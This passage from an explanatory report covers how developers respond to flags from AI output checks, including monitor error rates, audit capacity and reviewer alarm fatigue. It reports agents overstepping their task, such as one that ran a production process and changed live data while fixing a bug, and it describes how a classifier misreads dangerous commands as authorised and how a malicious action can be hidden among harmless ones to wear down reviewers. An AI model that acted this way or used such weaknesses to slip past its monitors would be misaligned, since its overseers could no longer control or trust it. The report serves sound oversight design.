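Collecting new labels takes time, and a small set may not be enough. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) had between 60 and 350 answered cases for calibration and aimed for an error rate of 5%. In four of six runs with one model, no threshold passed the test. In another, the search stopped when the strictest threshold failed, although more lenient ones would have passed. The firm with the valve is unlikely to have even 60 similar analyses that it knows to be right or wrong.

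### Methods that abstain less

Researchers in 2026 have mainly tried to answer more cases at the same error rate. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) keeps the cascade from *Trust or Escalate* but trains a separate confidence estimator, which met its target more reliably than the simulated annotators did.

*SCOPE* shows the judge the two replies in both orders and averages its preferences, so a judge that merely favours whichever reply comes first ends up with low confidence. To calibrate for a 10% error rate, the method adds 0.1 for each correct answer on the labelled data and subtracts 0.9 for each wrong one, and the total must be at least 1. Across three benchmarks and four judges, the method answered between 25% and 98% of comparisons, with error rates just under 10%. Its guarantee is weaker than the one in *Trust or Escalate*. It limits the error rate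 on average over possible sets of labelled data, so a developer with an unlucky set could exceed the limit.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes another approach, in which an unsure judge searches the web and tries again, abstaining only if it remains unsure. The judges were models that decided whether answers to factual questions were correct. On one set of questions, with a tolerated error rate of 20%, searching raised the share that Qwen3-8B could judge from 7% to 82%. But with a tolerated rate of 5%, none of the models could judge more than 2% of the questions in HotpotQA, a harder set. Searching also made the judge less certain in 14% to 29% of cases.

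There are two reasons for caution. The proof covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the main experiments used the best of many pairs. The "correct" labels for the main results came from another language model, which compared answers with a reference. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), which offers a similar guarantee, warns against treating its guarantee as a certificate of correctness.

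### When withholding does harm

Withholding an output is safe only if what happens without it is safe. Suppose the analysis had concluded that the valve was dangerous at its *present* pressure. Withholding the analysis would leave the plant running in conditions that might cause an accident, and a 1.2% chance that the analysis is bad would be a poor reason to withhold it.

An AI agent that abstains too late can also do more harm than one that never starts. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, such as a missing instruction or a conflicting record, and the agent should carry out one and decline or ask about the other. An agent that always refuses or always acts gets no pair fully right. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 59.5% of pairs right, and 13 of the 17 models were below 50%.

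Some agents noticed a problem only after taking an irreversible step. One cancelled a flight, then found a problem with the rebooking and stopped, leaving the traveller with no flight. A developer should therefore run any check that could lead to abstention before the first irreversible step. More capable models may not solve this by themselves, because the ability to abstain was largely independent of the ability to complete tasks.

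Abstention also leaves people with the harder cases. When Jung and colleagues collected several people's opinions on the same comparisons, an average of 90% of them favoured the majority choice where the method had answered, but 82% did where it had abstained. This suggests that the method abstained sensibly, but also that the people who take over will find those cases harder to settle.

### Act if any, most or all methods pass

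A developer can count passes instead of estimating a probability for each verdict pattern. The simplest rules are to use an output if any method passes it, if most do, or only if all do. The table compares these rules on a million outputs, using A, B and the tie-breaker C from the running example. Errors are independent, and one unit of harm equals the harm of withholding one good output.

| Use the output if | Bad outputs used | Good outputs withheld | Harm if a bad output costs 50 | Harm if it costs 1,000 |
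|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any method passes it | 608 | 10 | 30,400 | 608,000 |
| Most pass it | 174 | 1,678 | 10,400 | 175,700 |
| All pass it | 18 | 78,232 | 79,100 | 96,200 |

The strictest rule is the best of the three only when a bad output causes more than about 490 units of harm. Below about 4 units, the most permissive rule is best. If a bad output causes 50 units of harm, the strictest rule leads to more total harm than using every output unchecked, which would cause 50,000 units.

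Rules that count passes ignore which method flagged the output. If a bad output causes 500 units of harm, the majority rule and the all-pass rule each lead to about 88,000 units in total, while applying Chow's rule to each verdict pattern leads to about 60,000. Chow's rule withholds an output whenever A or B flags it. It ignores C because a flag from C is too weak to justify withholding an output that A and B both pass.

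The estimate that 18 bad outputs get past all three methods is also a best guess, and it assumes that the methods miss bad outputs independently of each other. If B and C missed everything A misses, 200 would get past.

Requiring another approval can therefore add very little. In the test with professional testers, requiring approval from both the tester and Claude Code's classifier would have blocked 943 of 1,053 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. Accepting approval from either one would have blocked only 137, so a careless reviewer does little harm as an extra check but a lot of harm if they can overrule the classifier.

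### Using the output with restrictions

An output can also be used with restrictions. Suppose restricting its use causes a loss of r but reduces the loss from a bad output from L to M. If p is the probability that the output is bad, the expected loss is r + pM. This is lower than the expected loss from unrestricted use when p is above r / (L − M), and lower than c, the loss from withholding, when p is below (c − r) / M.

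For example, suppose the loss is 1 from withholding an output, 500 from using a bad output without restrictions, and 0.2 from restricting use, and that the restriction reduces the loss from a bad output to 10. Restricted use is then best when the chance that the output is bad is between 0.04% and 8%. In the running example, this chance is within the range for outputs on which A and B disagree, below it for outputs that both pass, and above it for outputs that both flag. Restrictions suit disputed outputs because the chance that they are bad is too high for unrestricted use but usually too low to justify withholding them.

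The firm could restrict the scope by testing one valve on a rig, or make the change reversible by raising the pressure in small steps with an automatic return to the old setting. It could also wait until the next planned shutdown. Each restriction helps only if it would expose the problem in time. A short trial would not reveal that a seal fails after eight months, and waiting helps only if the firm uses the time to learn more.

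Claude Code restricts actions more tightly when they are harder to undo. The agent can edit files inside the project without a classifier check because the user can review the changes through version control. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. In most other cases, the agent is told why an action was blocked and can look for a safer way, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry.

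Claude Code goes back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of ordinary commands, so twenty false alarms would take about 5,000 such commands on average. If the errors were independent, any three given commands in a row would all be wrongly blocked only about once in 16 million times. The errors may not be independent, since an agent can try several versions of the same harmless command. Repeated blocks don't prove that the agent is doing something dangerous, but they do show that the disagreement is unlikely to be resolved without a person.

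The person who takes over is the weak point, because the professional testers approved most dangerous commands. Someone called in after repeated blocks may look more carefully, however. If no user is available to take over, Claude Code ends the process. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

A developer can also fall back on a weaker but better understood model. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, tested a related idea in which a coding agent's work moves closer to a safe minimal attempt as a group of overseers grows more concerned. Always using the minimal attempt solved 12% of the programming tasks, while always using the most thorough attempt solved 29%, but about half of the thorough attempts contained a deliberately planted weakness. Their system becomes more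 cautious only after harm has occurred, so they do not recommend relying on it for very rare catastrophes. It also needs a safe fallback, and a weaker model may have its own problems.

### Missile warnings and mammograms

Whether one flag should be enough depends on what it triggers. In breast screening, one radiologist's flag is enough to send a mammogram to a panel. The United States requires two different sources, mainly infrared satellites and radar, to confirm a missile attack before it retaliates. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* describes this requirement, known as *dual phenomenology*.

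Base rates explain part of the difference. Suppose, using invented figures, that an attack has a 1 in 10 million chance of happening on a given day, and that each sensor would certainly detect it but gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000. If one sensor raises an alarm, the chance of a real attack is about 0.1%. If both do and their false alarms are independent, it is about 91%. But if just 1 in 100 of the satellites' false alarms came with a false alarm from the radar, the chance falls to about 9%. The second sensor must therefore work differently from the first.

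In September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, suspected a false alarm and waited for other evidence of an attack, but none came. The system had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missiles. Another satellite of the same type might have made the same mistake, but radar would not have.

The cases also differ in which mistake people can undo. A panel that discusses a healthy woman's mammogram loses a few minutes, while a missed cancer may be untreatable by the time someone finds it. Nobody can take back a nuclear strike launched on a false alarm. A missed attack would also be a disaster, so waiting for confirmation makes sense only if it takes little time or the country could still retaliate afterwards.

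Both systems require more evidence for actions that are harder to reverse. One flag leads to a discussion of the mammogram, but a recall needs the panel's agreement. One missile alarm is enough for officers to check other sensors. A developer should therefore set a separate rule for each action. A single flag might be enough to delay an output, but permanently shutting down the system that wrote it should require more evidence.

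Requiring confirmation also has risks. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* argues that officers who think a surprise attack unlikely will tend to explain away real warnings, especially after false alarms, and that an enemy could exploit this. The second sensor may also be unable to detect the threat. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) examines a false alarm in Russia in 1995, when its satellites could show that no land-based American missiles were coming but could not reliably rule out submarine-launched ones. In 2022, Washington Monthly's *Russia's Antiquated Nuclear Warning System Jeopardizes Us All* reported that Russia still lacked reliable confirmation from both satellites and radar.

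The firm should ask whether the debate's judge could have seen what the probe detected. If not, the debate's pass is only weak evidence that the probe is wrong. The probe's flag alone is enough reason to keep the pressure where it is, because the firm can always raise it later.

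## Which responses remain affordable when most alarms are false?

The firm loses little by keeping one valve at its present pressure. A developer who responds the same way to every disputed output incurs that small loss about 30,000 times per million outputs, and in the running example nearly 99% of the disputed outputs are good. Whether a developer can keep using a response therefore depends heavily on how much is lost when the alarm is false.

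### What each response costs

Suppose that using a bad output costs 10,000 units. An audit costs 20 and catches 80% of bad outputs. Withholding a good output costs 50, and withholding a bad one costs nothing. Restricted use costs 10 and removes 60% of the harm from a bad output. These costs are only illustrative. If p is the probability that the output is bad, given the verdicts on it, the expected losses are

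normal use: 10,000p

audit: 20 + 2,000p

withholding: 50(1 − p)

restricted use: 10 + 4,000p

The 2,000 is the fifth of the harm that the auditor fails to prevent, and the 4,000 is the 40% that still occurs under restrictions. The table uses the probabilities calculated earlier for methods A and B.

| Verdicts | Normal use | Audit | Withholding | Restricted use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 7,368 | 1,494 | 13 | 2,957 |
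| Disagree | 127 | 45 | 49 | 61 |
| Both pass | 0.6 | 20 | 50 | 10 |

When both methods flag an output, withholding it is better than auditing it. The auditor would let through a fifth of the bad outputs, each causing 10,000 units of harm, while withholding wastes only the good outputs, which are about a quarter of those flagged by both. When both methods pass an output, normal use is by far the best choice. Auditing all 969,290 of these outputs would cost about 19 million units and prevent only 480,000 units of harm.

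When the methods disagree, auditing the output results in the lowest loss, but only 4 units less than withholding it. To keep that advantage, the auditor must catch at least 77% of bad outputs, and wrongly rejecting 10% of the good ones would eliminate it. If the auditor caught only 13.6% of bad outputs, like the testers who approved Claude Code's commands, the loss would be about 130, slightly more than using the outputs without an audit.

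### How the ranking changes

With these costs, normal use has the lowest expected cost when the chance that an output is bad is below 0.17%. Restricted use is best from there to 0.5%, an audit from 0.5% to about 1.5%, and withholding above that. The range for audits is narrow, so a fairly small change in the base rate can make a different response the better choice.

| Base rate | Disagreements that are bad | Normal use | Restricted use | Audit | Withholding | Cheapest |
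|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.013% | 1.3 | 10.5 | 20.3 | 50.0 | Normal use |
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.26% | 25.6 | 20.2 | 25.1 | 49.9 | Restricted use |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3% | 127 | 61 | 45 | 49 | Audit |
| 1 in 200 | 6.1% | 606 | 252 | 141 | 47 | Withholding |

Auditing disagreements is the best response only when the base rate is between about 1 in 2,600 and 1 in 870. Real rates can move out of that range from one model to the next. Misstatements about tool results rose enough between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that a developer with these costs should have switched from auditing disagreements to withholding the outputs.

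The cost of harm also changes which response is cheapest. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, normal use is cheapest if a bad output costs less than about 1,300, and restricted use is cheapest from there up to about 3,900. Audits are cheapest between 3,900 and 11,600, and withholding is cheapest above that. A bad valve analysis would cost more than 11,600, so an engineer's audit is worth paying for only if it is much more reliable than 80%.

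Audits are most useful when withholding a good output causes a large loss. If that loss were 200 instead of 50, perhaps because a customer was waiting for the output, an audit would be the best response until the chance that the output was bad reached about 8%.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

The developer can run method C, the tie-breaker from the earlier example, before choosing a response. If C's errors are independent, it flags about 1,745 of the 29,950 disputed outputs. The developer should withhold these flagged outputs, since 15% of them are bad. Only 0.4% of the outputs that C passes are bad, so restricted use has the lowest average loss for them. Together, these responses reduce the average loss on a disputed output from 45 to 27 without any audits, so C is worth running if it costs less than about 18 per output.

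Automated checks usually cost much less than that. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) tested 16 language models as judges of coding sessions. The cheapest judge it recommended cost $0.04 per session, and the most expensive panel it recommended, which used three models, cost $0.89. If one unit in the example is a dollar, the audit costs $20, about 22 times as much as the panel.

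If C's errors have a correlation of 0.25 with A's, the saving falls from 18 to about 8 per output, and the best policy still sends about 20,800 outputs to auditors. The check is still worth running, but it no longer solves the problem of finding enough auditors.

### How many disagreements a team can carry

At 15 minutes each, 29,950 audits take about 7,500 hours. If the million outputs come from one week of work and a reviewer can do 30 hours of careful auditing in that week, the developer needs 250 reviewers. For a given team,

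largest disagreement rate = (reviewers × hours each) / (hours per audit × number of outputs)

Ten reviewers have 300 hours a week, enough for 1,200 audits. That would cover disagreements on 0.12% of a million weekly outputs, but A and B disagree on 3.0%. The reviewers could audit every disagreement if the developer produced only 40,000 outputs a week. If each audit took a full working day, as it might for a forty-page engineering analysis, they could do about 37 a week.

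The practical limit is lower, because a team that is always fully occupied cannot catch up after a busy day. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer and cases that arrive at random, if each audit takes 15 minutes on average, the average time from arrival to verdict is 75 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and five hours when the reviewer is busy 95% of the time.

Delay matters most when the output is an action by an agent that is still running. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a hypothetical incident that produces 5,000 flags when staff can review only about 50 records of agent activity a week. Clearing the flags would take about two years, during which the agents could do more damage and set off more flags. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends placing human checkpoints where intervention can still change the outcome. A developer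 may learn something from auditing a command that ran last month, but can limit the harm only if it is still reversible.

### When the queue is too long

A team that can audit only 1,200 disputed outputs, chosen at random, needs a rule for the other 28,750. The next table gives the total loss on all one million outputs under several rules. The totals include losses from outputs that both methods flag, which are withheld, and from outputs that both pass, which are used.

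| Response to disagreements | Audits | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Audit all of them | 29,950 | 1,969,000 |
| Audit 1,200 and use the rest normally | 1,200 | 4,312,000 |
| Audit 1,200 and restrict the rest | 1,200 | 2,411,000 |
| Audit 1,200 and withhold the rest | 1,200 | 2,084,000 |
| Raise both thresholds and withhold the remaining disagreements | 0 | 2,150,000 |

What happens to unaudited outputs matters far more here than the audits do. Withholding them brings the total within about 6% of what 250 reviewers would achieve. Releasing them more than doubles the total, and it is easy to release them by accident if flagging an output only adds it to a list and doesn't stop it from going out.

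The last row assumes that higher thresholds reduce A to flagging 60% of bad outputs and 0.2% of good ones, and B to 50% and 0.1%. Disagreements fall from 29,950 to about 3,500 because the methods raise far fewer false alarms, and the share of disputed outputs that are bad rises to 14%. But 200 bad outputs now pass both methods and go into use without any flag, up from 60. In this example, it would be slightly better to keep the old thresholds and withhold every disputed output.

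*Correlating data from different sensors to increase the positive predictive value* points out that higher thresholds would make hospital monitors alarm less often, but also later in a patient's decline. Raising the threshold would also delay alarms from a monitor that adds up suspicious signs over an agent's steps.

### Which disputed outputs to audit first

If unaudited outputs go into normal use, reviewers should start with those where the probability of a bad output times the harm it would do is highest. An output with a 1% chance of causing 10,000 units of harm should come before one with a 5% chance of causing 500. A severity score can therefore be more useful than a simple flag. Apollo Research's judges score sessions from 1 to 10, so a team with time for 50 reviews can take the worst 50, and another team can choose its own threshold.

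Judges use the scale differently, so a fixed threshold needs care. In one of Apollo's examples, an agent asked to fix a bug also ran a full production process and changed live data. Sonnet 4.6 gave this a 2, Opus 4.8 a 5 and GPT-5.5 a 7. A rule that sent every score of 7 or more to a person would have caught it only if GPT-5.5 was the judge. Averaging different models worked better than running one model repeatedly, because their biases partly cancelled out. But the reference scores also came from language models, so the test measures agreement with a more elaborate grading process.

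The order reverses if the developer withholds every unaudited output. This already blocks the bad ones, so an audit can help only by clearing good ones for release. An audit's gain over withholding is 30 − 2,050p, which is largest for the outputs least likely to be bad. The gain is 5.4 for an output that only A flags and 1.1 for one that only B flags, so the team should start with A's flags even though B's are more often right.

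Alarms can be ranked without cancelling any of them. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) uses ranking only to decide what people review, and leaves the monitor's original decisions in force. In fraud detection, *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) assigns cases to minimise the expected cost of errors while keeping each reviewer within a workload limit.

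Reviewing a random sample of disagreements prevents less harm than following a good ranking, but the sample represents the whole queue better. Among 1,200 randomly chosen disagreements, about 15 would be bad, and the auditors would find about 12 of them. That is enough to notice if the rate of bad cases has doubled or tripled. A team could reserve a small part of its time for random review and spend the rest on the highest-ranked disagreements.

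### What false alarms do to attention

The calculations so far assume that an auditor catches 80% of bad outputs no matter how many good ones come in between, but experiments give good reason to doubt that. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, had 138 students work on a demanding task while alarms went off, 25%, 50% or 75% of which were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true. Most of the others responded to all of them or none.

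Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested a wider range of alarm reliability in a simulated chemical plant. In the first experiment, 56 students ordered chemicals while an alarm system checked the quality of the product. They couldn't check whether an alarm was true, but they knew how often alarms were. When 70% or 90% of alarms were true, the students responded to almost all of them. When 10% were true, they responded to only about 16% by the second half of the experiment.

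Ignoring most alarms was sensible in that experiment because the students lost as many points for a missed fault as for a false alarm, and ignoring alarms left them more time for their other task. In the running example, missing a bad output does 200 times as much harm as withholding a good one, but a reviewer who has just dismissed fifty false alarms may not feel that difference. Only 1.3% of the outputs on which A and B disagree are bad, far below the lowest rate that Manzey and colleagues tested.

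The results were much better in a second experiment, in which 80 new students could look up the true state of the product. Each check took about eight seconds and kept them from their other task. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, they checked nearly all of them and made the right decision 98% of the time. However, they got less other work done: in the groups where at most half of the alarms were true, students completed an average of about 61 orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

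Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds made little difference, though the amount of other work people had did matter. This suggests a developer should send evidence with each flag, such as the simulation log for the valve analysis, so the reviewer can check the flag quickly. But the experiments lasted less than about an hour and checking always gave the right answer, whereas an auditor's job is longer and the answer is often unclear.

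For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at work in a children's hospital for 210 hours. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward required no action. Nurses responded more slowly to a patient's alarms when that patient had set off more such alarms in the previous two hours. Alarm fatigue could explain this, but so could a heavier workload, which the researchers could not adjust for.

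In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) examined more than a million computer reminders about patient care, such as overdue vaccinations, that 112 clinicians had received. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. They were also less likely to accept reminders when more of them were repeats about the same patient. The number of patients or visits a clinician had made no clear difference, and acceptance of new reminders did not decline over the months. These are only associations, but they suggest that removing repeated flags may help more than reducing reviewers' hours or redesigning familiar alerts.

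The evidence is mixed on whether false alarms make people respond less often. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that people in a driving experiment ignored warnings whether or not the system was reliable, and it describes earlier studies in which drivers complied about equally often despite different false alarm rates. A developer therefore cannot assume that its auditors' response rates will fall with false alarms in the way measured in another field.

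*Oversight Has a Capacity* shows what such a curve would imply. Its simulated reviewer is perfect for the first C reviews, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. On a deliberately difficult set of 125 agent actions, with C at 50, the safest policy sent 72% of the actions to the reviewer and let through 22% of the dangerous ones. Sending every action to the reviewer let through 39%. An attacker could exploit the reviewer's declining reliability by surrounding one malicious action with harmless ones. With C at 25 and a guard that sent 88% of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions were enough for the attack to succeed 40% of the time. These results follow from the assumed curve, which no one has measured in people who review AI agents.

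Fatigue can also change what users allow. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had stopped reviewing the agent's actions by turning off approval requests, often to avoid answering hundreds in a session. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that overloaded oversight can go unnoticed for a long time before a failure reveals it, because reviewers keep approving outputs and the records look normal.

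### Two monitors in production

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that it had monitored tens of millions of sessions by its internal coding agents and received about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, fewer than 1 per 10,000 sessions. Its monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read everything the agent saw and did, including its reasoning, and more serious cases went to people within 30 minutes. Human review of 1,000 alerts at 15 minutes each would take 250 hours, which a large company could clearly manage. A and B would disagree far more often, on 300,000 of every 10 million sessions.

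That figure doesn't show how many of the alerts were right or how many bad sessions the monitor missed. OpenAI said the monitor caught everything its employees had reported, and more, but employees can report only what they notice. The count also includes only moderate alerts, not all flags. The small gap in coverage matters too, because OpenAI was monitoring 99.9% of the traffic, and the remaining 0.1% of 10 million sessions would be 10,000, ten times the number of moderate alerts.

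Anthropic published error rates for the auto mode classifier in the same month. The 0.4% false-positive rate comes from 10,000 real commands by agents working for Anthropic's employees, so the rate may differ for other users. The 17% miss rate comes from only the 52 dangerous commands mentioned earlier, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 9% to 30%. An employee refused each of these commands or someone flagged it later, so the sample leaves out dangerous commands that nobody noticed. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

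In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. A second classifier that was better at detecting dangerous commands might therefore make the same mistake.

The share of blocks that are false alarms also depends on how common dangerous commands are, which neither rate measures. If 1 in 1,000 of the commands reaching the classifier were dangerous, about five of every six blocks would be wrong. The rates also exclude actions that never reach the classifier, such as reading files or editing them inside the project.

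Auto mode can still be practical with so many false alarms, because the agent usually only has to retry once after each one. A million ordinary commands would produce about 4,000 false alarms, which would take people 1,000 hours to review if each required a 15-minute audit. Anthropic involves people only after the classifier has blocked an agent repeatedly, and accepts more missed dangers than a careful human reviewer might allow.

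OpenAI has since chosen a response that falls between a retry and a full audit. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that can pause a long-running agent and alert its user, who can resume the work if the alarm was false. The first version was deliberately conservative, and OpenAI has been tuning it to interrupt people less often. A pause preserves the work already done, so a false alarm delays the user and takes a few minutes of their attention. If the user is asleep, the agent may miss a night of work, but that is still a small loss if it was about to do something irreversible.

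## How can a response policy be tested when nobody knows the right answers?

A developer can count how often a pause was unnecessary only if someone can tell whether the agent was doing anything wrong. Every calculation so far depends on this, because each used known error rates for methods A and B and a base rate of 1 in 1,000. A developer whose model writes valve analyses may have only the methods' verdicts.

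A test only has to show whether the true share of disputed outputs that are bad is below, between or above two limits. With the costs in the last section, restricted use is better than an audit when the share is below 0.5%, and withholding is better when it is above about 1.5%. Several substitutes for known answers can help estimate where the share falls, though all of them miss some errors.

### Planted errors

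The most direct substitute for knowing the right answers is to plant known errors. The developer puts one error in each of a set of trusted outputs, runs every method on them, and counts how often each combination of verdicts occurs. If both methods pass the same 12 of 200 planted errors, the estimated rate of false agreement is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 10%. The developer must remove the planted errors before anyone uses the outputs.

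The rates for good outputs are easier to find. Nearly all outputs are good, so the disagreement rate between A and B across all outputs (3.00%) is almost the same as the rate across good outputs (2.96%). This shortcut fails for outputs that both methods flag, since most of those are bad.

Planted errors can also help estimate the base rate of bad outputs. Suppose auditors confirm that 560 of the 760 outputs flagged by both methods are bad. If both methods flag 56% of planted errors, the developer would estimate that there are 1,000 bad outputs in total. But if both methods flag only 28% of the errors the model makes on its own, there are actually 2,000.

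Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, measured this kind of gap in a system that answers questions about databases and withholds answers with a low confidence score. They planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each kind. The system withheld all the errors of four kinds that fixed rules could detect, such as a query to a table that doesn't exist, and 70% to 90% of the other four kinds, which a language model had to judge. But it withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model had produced by itself. It also withheld 35.7% of correct answers, so the likelihood ratio for these natural errors was only about 1.2. These last figures are less certain because a language model decided which natural answers were wrong.

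Natural errors may be harder to catch than planted ones because testers plant errors they can think of, and the methods were often designed for those same errors. Natural errors were also plausible enough for one model to write, so a similar model may rate them as plausible too. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) reports a small test in which AI agents failed in 11 of 30 runs without planted faults. The monitors tended to rank those failures as less suspicious than the healthy runs, with an AUROC of 0.31 to 0.42.

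Planted errors can also be harder to find than real ones. *DataTrace* (2026) tested AI agents that look for the causes of faults in data systems. GPT-5 found the cause of 43% of planted faults and 70% of real ones, but there were only ten real incidents, and their faults were of different types from the planted ones. The three models that were compared ranked in the same order on both sets. Planted errors may therefore be better for choosing between methods than for estimating how often each one fails, although three models are too few to establish that.

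A method's score on planted errors also depends on the mix of errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test with 100 errors planted in ten research papers. All the AI reviewers struggled with omissions, and seven of the errors were missed by all of them. Suppose a method catches 90% of wrong numbers and 20% of omissions. It will catch 55% of a planted set split evenly between the two, but only 27% of natural errors if nine in ten are omissions and the rest are wrong numbers. The developer should record the results for each kind of error separately.

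Planting test cases is hardest for a probe that reads a model's activations while the model writes, because editing the text afterwards doesn't change those activations. The developer would have to get the model itself to write something deceptive, and a model that lies on instruction may have different activations from one that lies unprompted.

Planted errors can test human auditors too. Many airports add stored images of weapons to X-ray images of luggage, partly to identify staff who miss too many (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Some of these images look unrealistic, so staff may recognise a test. Like the radiologists who read a set full of cancers, auditors may also catch a larger share of errors in a week with many planted ones than in other weeks. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an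 experiment with simulated luggage in which people's miss rate was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did.

### Random audits of passed outputs

Planted errors can't reveal kinds of error that nobody thought of. To find those, people have to review a random sample of the outputs that every method passed. If they find nothing wrong in n outputs, the *rule of three* gives 3/n as the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the share of passed outputs that are bad. The rule comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p, which gives about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

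| Audits, all clean | Share of bad outputs is below | Time at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 75 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 750 hours |
| 48,000 | 0.006% | 12,000 hours |

In the running example, 0.006% of the outputs that both methods pass are bad. To confirm a rate that low, reviewers would have to audit 48,000 of these outputs and find no bad ones. That would take ten reviewers 40 weeks at 30 hours a week each, and they would probably fail. If the true rate is 0.006%, they should find about three bad outputs, and the chance of finding none is only 5%.

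The rule also depends on reviewers making no mistakes. A reviewer who flags 2% of good outputs would raise about 960 false alarms in 48,000 audits, and someone would have to find the three real errors among them. If reviewers miss a fifth of bad outputs, the upper limit rises from 3/n to 3.75/n. If they always miss a certain kind of error, clean audits provide no evidence of how often it occurs, however many audits there are.

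Smaller audits can still rule out a very high miss rate. If an audit of 3,000 passed outputs finds no bad ones, the developer can be fairly confident that fewer than about 970 of the 969,290 passed outputs are bad. If so, and the methods flagged 940 bad outputs, together they caught at least 49% of all the bad outputs. If the audit had covered only 300 outputs and found no bad ones, that minimum would be 9%.

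### Contradictory claims

Testers can find some shared errors without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with a *logical complement*, so that exactly one of the two is true. For the valve, a pair might be "the seal withstands the higher pressure" and "the seal does not withstand the higher pressure". A method that accepts both claims must be wrong about one. If two methods each accept both, they have both accepted the false claim, even if nobody knows which one it is.

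The share of pairs on which this happens is the *consistency floor*, a lower limit on the rate of false agreement. For example, two methods might judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10. If both also accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, the rate of false agreement is 10% and the floor is 6%. The other 4 errors are *flips*, in which a method accepts the false claim and rejects the true one.

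More unlabelled data would not reveal shared flips. Suppose both methods accept the first claim in a pair and reject the second. Their verdicts are the same whether the first claim is true and both are right, or the second is true and both are wrong. For the same reason, unlabelled data can't set a useful upper limit on false agreement. Any claim that both methods accept might be false, so the only certain limit is the share of pairs in which both accept the same claim. For text verdicts, the median limit was between 71% and 94% on the four datasets, while false agreement was between 2% and 33%.

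The floor can also miss most of the false agreement. For text verdicts, it accounted for 71% to 98% of it at the usual thresholds, but only 30% to 78% once the researchers corrected for the models' readiness to answer "yes". For probes, the range was 5% to 77%. The 5% came from yes-or-no questions about a passage, where shared flips made up 73% of one type of probe's false agreement.

The developer also has to construct each pair so that exactly one claim is true. "The valve is safe at some temperatures" and "the valve is unsafe at some temperatures" may both be true, so a method that accepts both may have made no mistake. The test only works for methods that judge claims. It can't test a deception probe on a forty-page analysis, because the analysis has no complement.

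### Error rates from agreement alone

A more ambitious approach estimates every method's error rates from the verdicts alone. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed it for patient records in which nobody knows the true entry. In outline, it works like this:

1. Guess the right answer in each case, for example by majority vote.
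2. Estimate each observer's error rates as if the guesses were right.
3. Use those rates to recalculate how probable each answer is, giving more weight to observers who seem accurate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the figures stop changing.

Three methods provide just enough information to estimate their error rates without knowing the right answers. They produce eight verdict patterns, whose shares must add up to 100%, so the developer observes seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the base rate, three sensitivities and three false-positive rates. Two methods give only three numbers for five unknowns. But three methods are enough only if they err independently, because each correlation between their errors adds another unknown.

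Shared errors also make the methods look better than they are, as a simpler calculation with two methods shows. Suppose that, after auditors remove all the false alarms, A has flagged 800 bad outputs, B has flagged 700, and 560 of these were flagged by both. A caught 560 of B's 700, or 80%. If their errors are independent, A also caught 80% of all bad outputs, so there are 800 / 0.8 = 1,000 in total.

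If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, the two methods flag 606 of the same bad outputs. The same calculation then gives an estimated sensitivity of 87% for A and an estimated total of 924 bad outputs. If A flags everything that B flags, A's estimated sensitivity is 100%, and the estimated total leaves out the 200 bad outputs that both methods miss.

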